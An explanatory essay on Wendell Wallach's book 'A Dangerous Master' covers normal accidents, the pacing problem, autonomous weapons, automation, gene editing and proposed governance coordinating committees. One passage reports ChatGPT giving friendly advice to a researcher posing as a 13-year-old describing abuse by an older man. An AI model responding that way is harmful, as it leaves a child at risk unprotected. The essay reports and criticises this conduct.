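# Wendell Wallach's "A Dangerous Master": keeping emerging technologies under human control

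## What is the book, and why does it say technology is slipping beyond control?

*A Dangerous Master: How to Keep Technology from Slipping Beyond Our Control* is a book about emerging technologies by the American ethicist Wendell Wallach. Basic Books published it in June 2015, and Sentient Publications reissued it in 2024 with a new preface. Its subjects include artificial intelligence, robotics, synthetic biology, gene editing, nanotechnology, geoengineering and attempts to extend human life. Wallach argues that in all these fields new tools are arriving faster than anyone can learn to oversee them, and that the chances to steer them are real but brief.

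Wallach came to the subject late and from outside academia. According to the Carnegie Council's *Creative Reflections on the History & Role of AI Ethics* (2021), he took part in the civil rights and anti-war movements of the 1960s, spent some years as a spiritual mentor, and then started and ran two computer companies when personal computers were new. From 2005 he chaired the technology and ethics group at Yale's Interdisciplinary Center for Bioethics. He wrote *Moral Machines*, an early survey of whether engineers can make robots sensitive to right and wrong, with the philosopher Colin Allen.

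Wendell Wallach wrote *A Dangerous Master* for lay readers. In the 2024 preface, he explains that he was guided by the question of what people need to know to join the debates about new technologies. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity* (2024), he said decisions about these technologies matter too much to leave to policymakers, whom he ranks among the worst informed, or to the scientists and companies with a stake in their own inventions. The title comes from Christian Lous Lange, a Norwegian peace activist of the 1920s: "Technology is a good servant, but a dangerous master." Wallach quoted the line at the start of his launch talk, also called *A Dangerous Master* (2015), where he gave the most compact version of the book's argument.

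The fifteen chapters of *A Dangerous Master* (2015) fall roughly into three groups. The first five make the general case: "Navigating the Future", "A Prediction", "The C Words" (one of them is complexity), "The Pace of Change" and "Trade-offs". The next five cover biology and the human body: "Engineering Organisms", "Mastery of the Human Genome", "Transcending Limits", "Cyborgs and Techno Sapiens" and "Pathologizing Human Nature". The last group opens with "Drivers of the Storm", on the forces behind innovation. The remaining four chapters are mostly about remedies: "Terminating the Terminator", "Engineering for Responsibility", "Tools for Governance" and "Guild Navigators".

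### The prediction

In the launch talk, Wallach forecast a dramatic rise over the following 20 years, to 2035, in harms "made possible by the adoption of new technologies". These harms were social upheaval, economic and public health crises, environmental damage, and personal tragedies. The forecast is hard to test because he gave no baseline or number, and he said he hoped people would respond in ways that proved him wrong. "Made possible by" also describes only a loose causal link. His list of past tragedies that technology contributed to includes thalidomide, the Bhopal chemical disaster, Chernobyl, Fukushima, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, and the financial derivatives crisis, and human negligence played a large part in several of those.

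Wallach offered three reasons for thinking that technology is slipping beyond human control. People increasingly depend on complex systems they poorly understand. Innovation is moving faster than ethical and legal oversight. And each technology brings its own harms, so the number of things that can go wrong keeps growing.

Wallach uses the word "techstorm" for what the book calls an "incessant outpouring of groundbreaking discoveries and tools", a phrase quoted in *Riding the Techstorm*, Ronald Bailey's hostile review in Reason. In the launch talk, he explained that showers are good for spring flowers, but rain that never lets up is destructive. He draws a parallel with the Industrial Revolution. In *Surviving the Techstorm*, a 2016 review in Issues in Science and Technology, Eleonore Pauwels reports that Wallach grants that the new manufacturing brought benefits, but only after a period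 of child labor, unsafe work and misery for much of the workforce. The parallel is well chosen because a reader can accept everything the optimists say about the long run and still want to spare people the first decades.

The third reason is mostly that the risks of many technologies add up. In the talk, Wallach mentioned home-made pathogens, cyber conflict and unfair access to new technologies, among other things. Suppose, for illustration, that twenty technologies each carried an independent 2 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one such accident that year would be about one in three. Benefits add up too, and Wallach acknowledged that developers pursue nearly all of these technologies because they expect the benefits to far outweigh the risks. His forecast is only about disasters, which could become more common even as the world improved overall.

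### Why complex systems fail

The book's theoretical argument is based mainly on complexity. A complex adaptive system, such as a living organism or a financial market, has many interacting parts that adjust to one another. Under pressure it can reach a tipping point and reorganize itself into a different form. It also has emergent properties, which belong to the whole but to none of its parts. Wallach's example was consciousness, which people have but single nerve cells do not. Complex adaptive systems also sit inside other systems and exchange feedback with them.

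In the talk he gave five causes of failure. The first is incompetence or wrongdoing, as in BP's oil spill in the Gulf. The second is flawed design, as in the reactors at Chernobyl. The third is "normal accidents", in which something goes wrong although nobody has done anything wrong. The fourth is underestimating a known risk and failing to plan for an unlikely event, a mistake that is more serious when computers run through millions of events in a second. The fifth is the "black swan", a high-impact event that nobody foresaw. He put the derivatives crisis under the last two, since few people saw it coming but financiers could have asked what would happen if the property market fell.

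The normal accident is the most interesting of these, because better people and better management would not prevent it. The term comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, and the standard case is Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. On Wallach's account, three components failed at once. The engineers had thought about backups for each one but had never considered all three failing together. To consider that combination, they would have had to consider countless others.

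Engineers cannot check every combination of failures in a complex plant. If a plant has 1,000 components, each of which either works or fails, there are 1,000 possible single failures, 499,500 pairs, and about 166 million groups of three. The total number of combinations has 302 digits. A real plant has more parts than that, and some of them can partly fail. Most combinations are presumably harmless, but engineers cannot tell which ones without checking them.

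Having too many combinations to check would matter less if operators had time to work out what was happening. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow therefore adds a second condition, tight coupling. AHRQ, the US health-care quality agency, explains that a tightly coupled process depends on time, because once it starts, it has to finish within a certain period. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow also argues that adding warnings and safeguards, the usual response, can create new kinds of accident because each addition can interact with the rest of the system. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

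Wallach's five causes are less separate than they look in his list, since his example of bad design is also one of Perrow's examples of a safety measure backfiring. According to MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), investigators who look for unexpected interactions between design flaws, human errors and safety devices that backfire often find them.

Perrow's theory implies that accidents in such systems will keep happening, but not that they will happen more often. That conclusion requires a growing share of life to run on complex, tightly coupled systems, which Wallach asserted in the talk, plausibly but without measuring it. The theory also suggests loosening the coupling as a remedy. In a conference abstract from the same year, *A Comprehensive Set of Approaches to Maintain Control of Emerging Technologies*, Wallach proposed separating critical infrastructure from overly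 complex systems.

### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The second reason is the pacing problem, the gap between the arrival of a technology and the arrival of the laws, regulations and oversight meant to make it safe. Adam Thierer, an opponent of precautionary regulation, quotes the book on this point in the Technology Liberation Front's *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016). Wallach concedes there that the problem has always existed but claims that accelerating innovation is making it worse. In the talk he declined to say whether the acceleration is exponential, as some enthusiasts hold. His argument does not depend on this, because the gap widens whenever technology speeds up more than oversight does, and would also widen if oversight slowed down.

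Some of Wallach's evidence is about stalled oversight. He told Mic, in *If You Don't Fear a Robot Takeover*, that nobody was in charge of comprehensive oversight, using small drones as an example. The American Civil Liberties Union challenged the US aviation regulator over privacy, and the regulator, in his telling, took that as an excuse to do nothing. Congress then made it write rules, which it did slowly, and companies that wanted to deliver by drone, including Amazon, challenged the result. In the 2021 Carnegie Council interview, he said that whenever legislators try to rein in a technology, someone tells them that they do not understand it and will damage innovation.

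Even quick and competent regulators would face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody can predict its social consequences then. By the time the bad consequences show, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that it is extremely difficult to control.

In the talk, Wallach rejected the dilemma's "simplistic binary logic". He argued that every technology passes through inflection points between too early and too late, when people can still change its course and a small change can lead over time to a very different outcome. This is the basis for the "upstream governance" he advocates in the book, which means shaping a technology during research and design, before society depends on it.

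As a technology spreads, regulators learn more about its harms but have less power to change it. Inflection points answer Collingridge's dilemma only if there is a period when regulators have both enough knowledge and enough power to act. Wallach's two examples of action taken in time ought to show such a period.

One is pandemic preparedness. After outbreaks of bird flu and swine flu, health authorities feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, which by Wallach's figures killed 3 to 5 percent of the world's population, and they built up communications and infrastructure to catch an outbreak early. This shows institutions preparing for a harm that had not yet happened. But influenza is a natural hazard, with no developers to persuade and no customers who had come to rely on it, so the hard half of the dilemma never arose. Covid-19 arrived less than five years after the talk. In the 2024 preface,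 Wallach names the rapid development of mRNA vaccines, a case where speed was beneficial, as the main contribution of emerging technologies during that pandemic.

The other example is the US Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that human genes cannot be patented. Wallach said people believed at the time that patents already covered 44 percent of them. The ruling is better evidence against Collingridge because it came late, after companies had built businesses on those patents, and a single unanimous decision still changed the rules. However, it is poor evidence for upstream governance, because the court decided who could own genes and did not address the safety of altering them. Pauwels, who approves of the ruling, says it removed a major barrier to innovation, so it probably sped up genomics.

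Wallach needs a case in which people saw that a new technology might do harm, were unsure how much, and redirected it before it became entrenched. Neither example fits this description. The gene ruling does suggest that a technology can still be controlled later than Collingridge feared. Recognizing an inflection point while there is still time to act is harder, and Wallach admits that it is difficult to tell when to step in and how much control to impose.

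### Against the optimists, and the pessimists

Wallach argues that people miss the windows partly because of hype. A reader's blog, *TECHNO SAPIENS?* (2015), reproduces a passage in which he complains that a "hype machine" exaggerates each step in AI. He grants that the victories of IBM's Deep Blue at chess and its Watson at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* were noteworthy, but says that each exposed new layers of difficulty. He makes the same complaint about a paraplegic who steered a wheelchair by thought alone, a real feat that enthusiasts inflated into proof that minds and machines would soon merge. Hype leads people to expect enormous benefits very soon, which inclines them to accept the risks without scrutiny.

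He also doubts that every problem has a technical fix. In the talk, he gave the example of the promise, then 30 or 40 years old, that technology would lower the cost of health care. He said US costs were growing 6 to 8 percent a year, and that most analysts attributed at least half of that growth to new medical technologies or the spread of existing ones. Health spending was $3.05 trillion, enough to rank as the world's fifth-largest economy, ahead of France. That was 17 percent of national output, and he expected it to reach 20 percent by the end of the decade.

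The example rebuts the promise of lower costs, but it does not show that the money was wasted. An audience member objected that scans help doctors choose the right treatment and that people are living longer. Wallach did not dispute the value of either, but retreated to the narrower claim that not every hospital needs an MRI machine and that countries such as Canada and Switzerland get more for their money. That comparison slightly weakens his example, because hospitals in those countries buy scanners too. Much of the American problem must therefore lie in how the country pays for medicine.

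Commercial and military pressure also makes technology harder to control. According to Pauwels's summary, talk of immediate benefits allows the biomedical industry and the military-industrial complex to escape scrutiny and entrench their products quickly, while the public has little say beyond what it buys. The book concedes that a country with stricter precautions is at a disadvantage in the race to be first with a new tool, which gives every government a reason to keep its precautions light.

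Wallach is not a pessimist about technology, and he has said repeatedly that he is not a Luddite. In the talk he mocked both the people who think we are "going to hell in a handbasket" and those who see a highway to heaven. He said that forecasters who predicted mass starvation in the 1960s had not allowed for high-yield grains. This example is awkward for his other argument, because the grains were a technical fix that worked. He also said that technological development can stagnate as well as overheat, and that governments should stimulate it where it stagnates.

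In the book, Wallach asks for "a humanly manageable pace", which Pauwels explains as a pace at which individuals, institutions and governments can make informed decisions. A society whose institutions learned faster could therefore safely allow faster innovation. In the 2021 interview, Wallach proposed a stricter test, under which using a system is unacceptable if people do not understand what it is doing or cannot control it, whether in weapons or in trading. Applied literally, this test would shut down a good part of the financial markets, which he had given as an example of a complex system that can behave unpredictably.

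## What does it say about AI, robots and biotechnology, and how does that look now?

### Human-level AI

Artificial intelligence is the hardest case for that test, because engineers now build very capable systems whose inner workings they cannot follow in detail. Wallach did not foresee this. In the launch talk, he called himself a "friendly skeptic". He liked engineers' can-do spirit, but doubted that anybody knew enough about intelligence to build the equivalent of a human mind, let alone one that far exceeded it.

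The history of artificial intelligence supported him. In the podcast interview *90. An ethos for the future with Wendell Wallach*, Byford and Wallach (2024) discuss the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name. The researchers there expected a machine to play chess like a grandmaster within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, until 1997.

After AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, Wallach pointed out in the Carnegie Council's *The Pros, Cons, and Ethical Dilemmas of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the program had played or studied millions of games and Lee perhaps tens of thousands, yet Lee still won one of their five games. He called superintelligence "a very distant prospect". But he praised the engineers already working on how to control it, since it may be too late to manage by the time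 anyone knows whether it is achievable.

AI has since gone far beyond what Wallach thought anyone knew how to build. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Whether this amounts to human-level intelligence depends on the definition. Wallach wrongly assumed that people must understand intelligence before they can make it. He had described a counterexample himself in 2016, when he explained that a neural network finds patterns in a mass of data by itself, and that nobody necessarily knows what its middle layers are doing.

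Wallach was also slow to update his views. In June 2024 he told Byford that many computer scientists had shortened their forecasts when large language models appeared, but were lengthening them again as they learned the models' flaws. Over the next two years, forecasts got shorter instead.

Wallach's remaining skepticism is philosophical. In the same conversation with Byford, he objects to the assumption behind most forecasts of human-level AI, that a mind is nothing more than computation shaped by evolution. He finds this too simple and too materialistic. He also grants that machines probably exceed people in some faculties, and admits surprise at how much apparent intelligence comes out of systems that only play with language. His objection concerns what a mind is, so a machine that outperformed people at all intellectual work would not refute it. For the same reason, the objection is not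 much use for predicting what machines will do.

In the 2024 preface, Wallach distinguishes knowing from understanding, quoting a line he credits to Albert Einstein: "Any fool can know. The point is to understand." ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, can produce insightful words and creative verse, he writes, but it does not in any sense understand their depth of meaning. He also recounts two of its blunders. A lawyer with 30 years' practice in New York filed a brief written by ChatGPT that cited six fake cases. When a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl described plans with an older man that plainly amounted to abuse, the program gave her friendly advice where any decent adult would have raised the alarm.

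The fake cases are weak evidence for a permanent limit, because they show only what one generation of models got wrong. Wallach leaves open whether understanding an idea means using it correctly in a situation nobody has met before or having an inner experience of its depth. A system that proves a new theorem has some understanding in the first sense, but nothing a system does could be evidence for or against understanding in the second.

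The advice to the child is a more lasting worry, because the program lacked moral judgment rather than information. In the Carnegie Council's *The Intersection of AI, Ethics, & Humanity, with Wendell Wallach* (2024), Wallach said that language models had produced mixed results when tested on basic moral decisions that a high-school student gets right. He would not let such a model decide anything without review by a person of ordinary moral intelligence. The models' progress in mathematics does little to settle this, because a computer can check a proof line by line, but there is no comparable way to check a moral decision. In *AI x Multilateralism*, a 2026 podcast from the UN Library & Archives Geneva, Wallach revisited the book and continued to stress the urgent need for oversight that aligns technology with human and environmental interests.

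### Weapons that choose their own targets

Wallach opposed autonomous weapons, which can pick a target and kill it without a person directly in the loop. His case against them never depended on human-level AI. In the talk, he counted himself part of the campaign to ban them but doubted its method, an arms-control agreement through the United Nations. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomous weapons are harder to identify because they may differ from remote-controlled ones by "a few lines of code", or by a switch that someone installs after the inspectors leave.

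He instead wanted a moral principle, adopted through human rights bodies, that machines must not make decisions that kill people. Governments would treat such killing as *malum in se*, a Roman term for an act that is evil in itself and not merely against the rules. He cited slavery, which people accepted for thousands of years, as proof that the list of such evils can grow. Even before the campaign began, he had asked for an executive order from the US president declaring that lethal autonomous robots violate existing humanitarian law.

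A principle does not solve the problem of the few lines of code. A government willing to deceive inspectors will also break a moral rule in secret, and after a strike outsiders may have no way to tell whether a person or a program chose the target. A principle is still worth having because it can give officers, engineers and voters a reason to refuse, but it works best in countries where refusing is safe.

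Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech and a colleague of Wallach's, takes the contrary view. He believes he can program robots to follow the laws of armed conflict and the rules of engagement, and that they would then behave more responsibly than human soldiers. He calls this low-hanging fruit. Part of his evidence is research from the US Surgeon General's office on how badly soldiers follow those laws. By Wallach's account, it found that most would not report a comrade who had committed an atrocity. Arkin's argument only requires robots to behave better than frightened and angry people, not perfectly.

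Wallach called this "a little naïve". He thought such robots could be used only in very tightly constrained settings, because nobody knew how to make a machine distinguish a combatant from a civilian. He conceded that people also struggle when a terrorist dresses as a villager, but said they have an awareness that engineers could not yet reproduce.

That reply could become outdated, as Wallach partly admitted. When a Carnegie Council interviewer asked him in 2016 whether machines might one day be more ethical than human beings, he answered, "There might be." If that happened, his view that such weapons are *malum in se* would commit him to defending a ban on a weapon that killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do. He gave little argument for that position beyond the comparison with slavery.

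He had two better arguments. A country that risks few of its own soldiers finds it easier to start a war, but the war may not stay easy. Few of the invading troops died in the invasion of Iraq, but many died in the insurgency that followed. Autonomous weapons on two sides could also react to each other faster than anyone can follow, as trading programs do in a stock-market flash crash, and a "flash war" might kill a thousand people before anyone understood what had set it off. Both dangers remain even if every robot obeys the law perfectly. Elke Schwarz makes a similar objection in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026). Schwarz wants people to spend less time asking how to make weapons comply with the law and more time asking whether present policy is leading to a more violent future.

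Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014. Howard (2021), in *Main Themes in Chapters 12 and 13*, teaching slides on the book, describes how the talks had shifted by 2019 from a call for a ban to a call for "meaningful human control". Governments can accept that phrase more easily, partly because they can read it in different ways. Wallach read it strictly. He thought a person had to be present when the crucial decision is made, and that handing the decision to a machine hours or weeks earlier does not count. The Geneva talks run by consensus, so a single military power can block a treaty. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to take the matter further, with Russia among those against, but such votes are not binding.

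The US government did not adopt the executive order Wallach proposed. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which permits much that he would forbid. There has been slight progress on the human rights route he suggested. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?* reports that the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights on October 6, 2026, without a vote. The resolution addresses AI's implications for human rights in general and falls far short of declaring machine killing evil in itself.

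The United States and China have also said they support human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and both governments voiced support for human control again in 2026. Wallach distrusts this kind of statement. He told the Carnegie Council in 2024 that both countries publicly call for strong international governance, but that what he had heard about their conduct in private made him think they did not want it.

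### Who answers for a machine

Killing is the extreme case of a wider worry about who is to blame when a machine does harm. Wallach said in 2015 that a device's maker is, in principle, liable for it. But he saw people diluting responsibility in many areas of life, and he feared that increasingly autonomous machines would undermine the rule that some person or company must answer for any technology it deploys. For example, if a nurse follows bad advice from software that a hospital bought from one firm and that runs on another firm's model, the nurse, the hospital and both firms can each blame the others.

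Wallach proposed that engineers decide, while designing a system, who would be responsible if it failed. They already choose components so that a machine will not overheat, and he wanted them to treat responsibility as the same kind of requirement. He expected this to lead them to different platforms that people could control better, or that companies would at least accept responsibility for. The idea is sound, but it requires a company to give up a powerful design because it is hard to predict. Large neural networks are hard to predict, but companies adopted them because they worked so much better than the alternatives.

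Wallach also wanted ethicists and social theorists to join design teams as working members, "not as naysayers". He wanted public funding for a technology to come with money for studying its social effects. He cited the US nanotechnology program as a precedent, though it had spent only 0.3 percent of its budget on such research. Nine years later he complained to the Carnegie Council that hardly any money was going into AI safety and security compared with the billions spent on expanding the models.

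Wallach and three colleagues, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, brought philosophers and computer scientists together in workshops over three years, with a grant from a fund that Elon Musk had financed. Wallach found the computer scientists "amazingly cavalier" about ethics, as Byford and Wallach record. The computer scientists preferred to talk about value alignment, meaning engineers should match a machine's values to human ones, and for a while the shift to this term sidelined the philosophers. Wallach thinks this is changing, because anyone who works seriously on alignment soon has to ask which values to use and whose they are.

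His most ambitious remedy, from *Moral Machines*, is to build machines that weigh moral considerations themselves. He does not think a list of rules will be enough. In Isaac Asimov's stories, robots follow three simple laws, the first of which forbids harming people, and the laws keep confusing them. A robot might not know, for example, that a medic holding a knife over a wounded soldier means no harm. People rely on empathy and a sense of what others are thinking, and Wallach argues that machines would need something that serves the same purpose.

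Self-driving cars show that agreeing on values can be as hard as building them into machines. Suppose a car can avoid a group of children only by driving off a bridge and killing its passenger. In research that Wallach described to the Carnegie Council, most people wanted the car to do whatever killed the fewest people, but most of them also said they would not buy such a car. If that kept millions of people driving themselves, the rule could lead to many more deaths than it prevented, since a US government study had found that human error was a factor in as many as 93 percent of accidents. Wallach had once proposed a dial that would let owners set their car's ethics. By 2016 he had decided that engineers should not program cars to make this choice at all, so he declined to apply his own remedy to the best-known example of the problem. Companies have since trained language models to take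 moral considerations into account, though their methods are still imperfect.

### Work and wages

Wallach's warning about jobs was sounder than the figure he used to support it. In the talk, he said that by some estimates computers could take over 47 percent of existing American jobs. The figure comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who published it in 2013. It is the share of employment in occupations at high risk of automation, "perhaps over the next decade or two". Frey and Osborne were estimating what machines might be able to do, but how many people lose their jobs also depends on wages, regulation and what new work appears.

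His other comparison presented stock-market values as earnings. He said that the three big Detroit carmakers of 1990 brought in "I think, $36 billion in profit" with over a million workers, and that Apple, Facebook and Google brought in over $1 trillion with 137,000. When James Manyika and Michael Chui of the consulting firm McKinsey made the comparison in 2014, they gave the two groups nearly equal revenues of about $250 billion each, not adjusted for inflation. The corrected figures still support his point, because the technology companies took in about as much money with roughly a ninth of the workers, and investors valued them some 30 times as highly.

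Wallach concluded that when a robot replaces a worker, the income from the work goes to whoever owns the robot, so he spoke of a "distribution crisis" that no technology would solve. He added that half of Americans could not find $2,000 within a month for an unexpected expense. When asked for a remedy, he mentioned guaranteed work and a guaranteed minimum wage but said he did not know which was right. He did not blame the engineers. The president of a robotics company had told him that it planned to automate moving boxes, a job that perhaps 25 to 100 million people do. Wallach saw nothing wrong with taking away inhuman work as long as society found the workers another income.

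Wallach's source, Frey and Osborne, treated creative work as one of the barriers to automation, and neither they nor Wallach foresaw that writers would come under pressure early. In 2024 Wallach told the Carnegie Council that he had not imagined technological unemployment arriving so dramatically that "writers can no longer make a living". That is an impression, not a statistic, and total employment could remain steady even while particular trades collapse. He now proposes what he calls trade-off ethics, under which a decision to automate is ethical only once the person making it has worked out who will be harmed, and where, and has done something about the harm.

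### Engineered organisms and edited genes

In biotechnology, engineers can sometimes build the safeguard into the organism itself. Wallach's example is a "suicide gene" that keeps a crop plant from reproducing. Monsanto bought the company that had developed it, then promised after a public outcry never to use it. Farmers who save seed from one harvest to plant the next had an obvious reason to oppose it. Wallach suggested reconsidering the gene, because a plant that cannot reproduce is also less likely to spread its altered genes to other plants.

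He also praised George Church, a Harvard geneticist who proposed building synthetic organisms with altered DNA and metabolic pathways that no natural organism uses. Church's laboratory reported a version of this in 2015, with bacteria that need an artificial amino acid to live and so die if they escape. Wallach admitted that all such schemes restrain only the scientists who choose to use them.

When Wallach wrote the new preface in November 2023, he knew of no clear evidence that a released engineered organism had caused a major crisis, although he mentioned the rumors that Covid-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. This did not reassure him. In 2024 he said that a technology generally takes about ten years to get from the laboratory into the world, and CRISPR, which made gene editing fast, dates from 2012. High-school students have used it. Even a well-meant project, such as editing locusts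 so that they stop swarming over poor farmers' crops, could have side effects, and he complained that nobody had done the research.

Editing human embryos raises a different problem, because the changes pass to later generations. In the talk, Wallach said that scientists had called for a moratorium on editing human genetic material and that China had immediately announced such work, on liver tissue. He seems to have confused the details. The Chinese experiment reported that spring used human embryos that could not develop, and it concerned an inherited blood disease. Pauwels, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that the popular image of gene editing as molecular scissors hides the risk of cuts in the wrong place, and that a moratorium among experts is no substitute for public debate. The call for a moratorium also did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November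 2018 the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, the first such case. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Parents are still far from being able to design their children. Wallach explained to the Carnegie Council that people have only 20,000 to 25,000 genes, far fewer than scientists had expected, so most traits come from many genes interacting. He said a change that improves one trait may therefore damage others.

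Wallach's deeper objection to enhancement would hold even if it worked. Transhumanists hope that people will direct their own evolution and become something better. In the book, Wallach says this outlook "mechanizes, biologizes, and pathologizes human nature", treating ordinary human limits as defects in a machine. Pauwels finds his view "unduly Manichean", meaning that he divides the debate too neatly into good and evil. But she shares part of his concern, because talk of fixing people's biology draws attention away from where they live and how much money they have, which also affect their health. Wallach is more flexible about particular cases than about principles. Discussing a drug that raised some children's exam scores, he told the Carnegie Council that he was not saying parents should refuse it, only that they would need to ask hard questions first.

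So far gene editing has mostly been used to treat sick people. Wallach's preface mentions a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell anemia, which American regulators approved a month after he finished writing. The disease comes from a fault in a single gene, which makes it one of the few that suit the method. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disorder, using an edit they had designed for that one child in about six months. While Wallach was drafting the preface, surgeons in Maryland reported that Lawrence Faucette was doing well with a heart from a pig that had received ten gene edits, but he died a week later.

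Wallach worried that the rich would buy genetic advantages for their children. The sickle cell treatment has created a similar divide between rich and poor, even though it isn't an enhancement. It costs more than $2 million a patient, and about 8 million people have the disease, many of them in Africa. Treating them all at that price would cost about $16 trillion, or roughly half of what the United States produces in a year.

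## What are governance coordinating committees, and were they ever tried?

A governance coordinating committee, or GCC, would monitor one field of technology and get everyone involved in overseeing it to work together. Wallach proposed GCCs to address gaps in oversight. For example, American regulators assessed the sickle cell treatment for safety and effectiveness, but it was not their job to ask who could afford it or whether anyone should use the same tool on embryos. Nobody has yet set up a GCC, although Wallach spent years trying.

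Wallach developed the idea with Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), they say older problems, such as asbestos in workplaces, usually involved one agency and a limited group of companies and campaigners. Gene editing and AI span many industries. Several agencies each oversee part of the field, while courts, state governments, standards bodies, companies and campaigners make their own rules or demands.

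Their main example is American policy in the 2000s on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials a few billionths of a meter across. The federal government coordinated its own agencies through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, ran a separate project that published reports and held meetings. The National Science Foundation paid for university centers on nanotechnology and society. The chemical company DuPont wrote a risk framework with the Environmental Defense Fund, the European Union wrote a code of conduct, and at least three standards bodies addressed the subject. There were more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes.

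Marchant and Wallach grant that this variety was partly a strength, but they say the efforts never combined into something big enough to make a difference. They give no example of a harm that went unprevented as a result. Johnson and Bowman (2021), in *A Survey of Instruments and Institutions Available for the Global Governance*, found that international standards did more than any other tool to fill the gaps in nanotechnology oversight. One committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had published 95 of them by November 2021, so a good deal of coordination happened without a GCC. But a limited number of countries drafted the standards, and participation fees can exclude poorer groups. A GCC might therefore have helped most by bringing in the people the standards process left out.

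### How a committee would work

The proposal goes back to a conference talk in Phoenix in May 2013. Marchant and Wallach (2013), in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, wanted a committee to monitor a technology, persuade the parties involved that cooperation was in their interest, and "modulate" the technology's development. They expanded on this in a book chapter that year. Wallach then included the idea in *A Dangerous Master*, and Marchant and Wallach's 2015 article compares the committee to an orchestra conductor.

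Each field would have its own committee, and a council of representatives from all the committees would look for problems that cross fields. In the book, as Technology Liberation Front quotes it, Wallach proposes putting "accomplished elders who have already achieved wide respect" in charge. The article suggests retired leaders from industry, government, the military or universities, who would take on the job as a personal mission. They would lend the committee their reputations, and a staff would do the daily work.

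Wallach and Marchant's later paper, *An Agile Ethical/Legal Model for the International and National Governance of AI* (2018), lists the functions of a governance coordinating committee. The committee would collect every significant program and proposal for governing the field, then look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It would give early warning of problems that no program covered, and score programs against their own goals. It would also host negotiations and provide information that journalists and the public could trust. For example, a committee for drones could have pointed out that the aviation regulator was not going to deal with surveillance. It could then have worked out with manufacturers, legislators and privacy groups who should do so and who would pay.

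A committee could also try to change a field's pace, though it would have to rely on persuasion. It might speed up research by helping companies resolve patents that block one another, or advise developers to hold a product back until someone had dealt with the problems it would cause.

The committee would have to try remedies in a fixed order. It would start with soft governance, meaning standards, codes of conduct, certification and other measures that governments do not directly enforce. It would turn to hard governance, meaning laws and regulators, only if soft measures were impossible or insufficient. The 2018 paper adds an earlier step, asking whether better engineering or a change in social norms would solve the problem. Wallach and Marchant prefer soft measures because they are faster to write and revise than laws and can apply across borders.

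They also thought the order would give a committee bargaining power. It could tell an industry that if companies did not regulate themselves, it would recommend a law they would like less, and legislators would listen because the committee had tried everything else first. But the threat works only if companies expect the legislature to act. Wallach's own argument for the committees is that legislatures are too slow, which companies also know.

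### Precedents and money

The closest precedent is the International Council on Nanotechnology, which brought industry and other interested groups together to discuss risks. It ran a database of safety studies and a wiki on how to handle nanomaterials. Companies paid $50,000 a year to belong, which made some campaigning groups reluctant to take part, and by 2015 the council was no longer active. Two foundation-backed projects that did similar work, one on food biotechnology (2001 to 2007) and the Wilson Center's on nanotechnology (2005 to 2011), had also closed. Marchant and Wallach cite all three as evidence that coordination is useful, but the three also show how hard it is to keep funding it.

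A governance coordinating committee would be permanent and open, and would involve the interested parties themselves, sometimes hundreds of organizations, without expecting them to agree. The National Research Council instead gathers 12 to 20 experts with no direct stake in an issue, who meet for a year or two, partly in private, and write a report they can all sign.

The article suggested funding from Congress, a private foundation, or a mix of government and industry money like that of the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry fund jointly. The mix looks the most promising, because the institute has studied air pollution since 1980 even though its two funders are often opponents on the subject. Marchant and Wallach advised against relying on industry alone. They recommended a pilot in AI and robotics or in synthetic biology, where there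 were few oversight bodies and people had not yet taken fixed positions, as they had on genetically modified food.

### How voluntary rules could get some force

The obvious weakness of soft governance is that nobody has to obey it. In their 2018 paper, Wallach and Marchant respond by proposing several indirect means of enforcement, which a committee would help arrange.

The neatest way to enforce a code written by a governance coordinating committee (GCC) relies on the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against "deceptive and unfair" business practices. The FTC has come to treat a company that breaks a public promise as deceiving its customers. A GCC could therefore write a code for AI and persuade companies to sign it, and the FTC could pursue any signatory that broke it. This method would not work against companies that never signed.

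Lawsuits could put pressure on some of those companies. When an injured person sues, the court has to decide whether the maker took reasonable care, and if no regulation applies, it may consider a private standard. Having met the standard is a partial defense, and having ignored it is evidence of carelessness. Courts give more weight to widely accepted standards, so a committee's endorsement could matter.

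Insurers became wary of risks with no clear upper limit after their losses on asbestos. Wallach and Marchant report that those covering nanotechnology companies increasingly insist on a risk-management program, often one that includes a voluntary code. Governments and large companies can also refuse to buy from suppliers that do not meet a standard, which is how the quality standard ISO 9000 spread. Journals could reject papers from researchers who break the rules, and funders could reject their grant applications.

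These methods work better in some fields than in others. A university biologist needs journals and grants, but the leading AI companies pay for their own research and can publish it on their own websites. For these companies, the methods that matter are those that work through customers, insurers, courts and the FTC.

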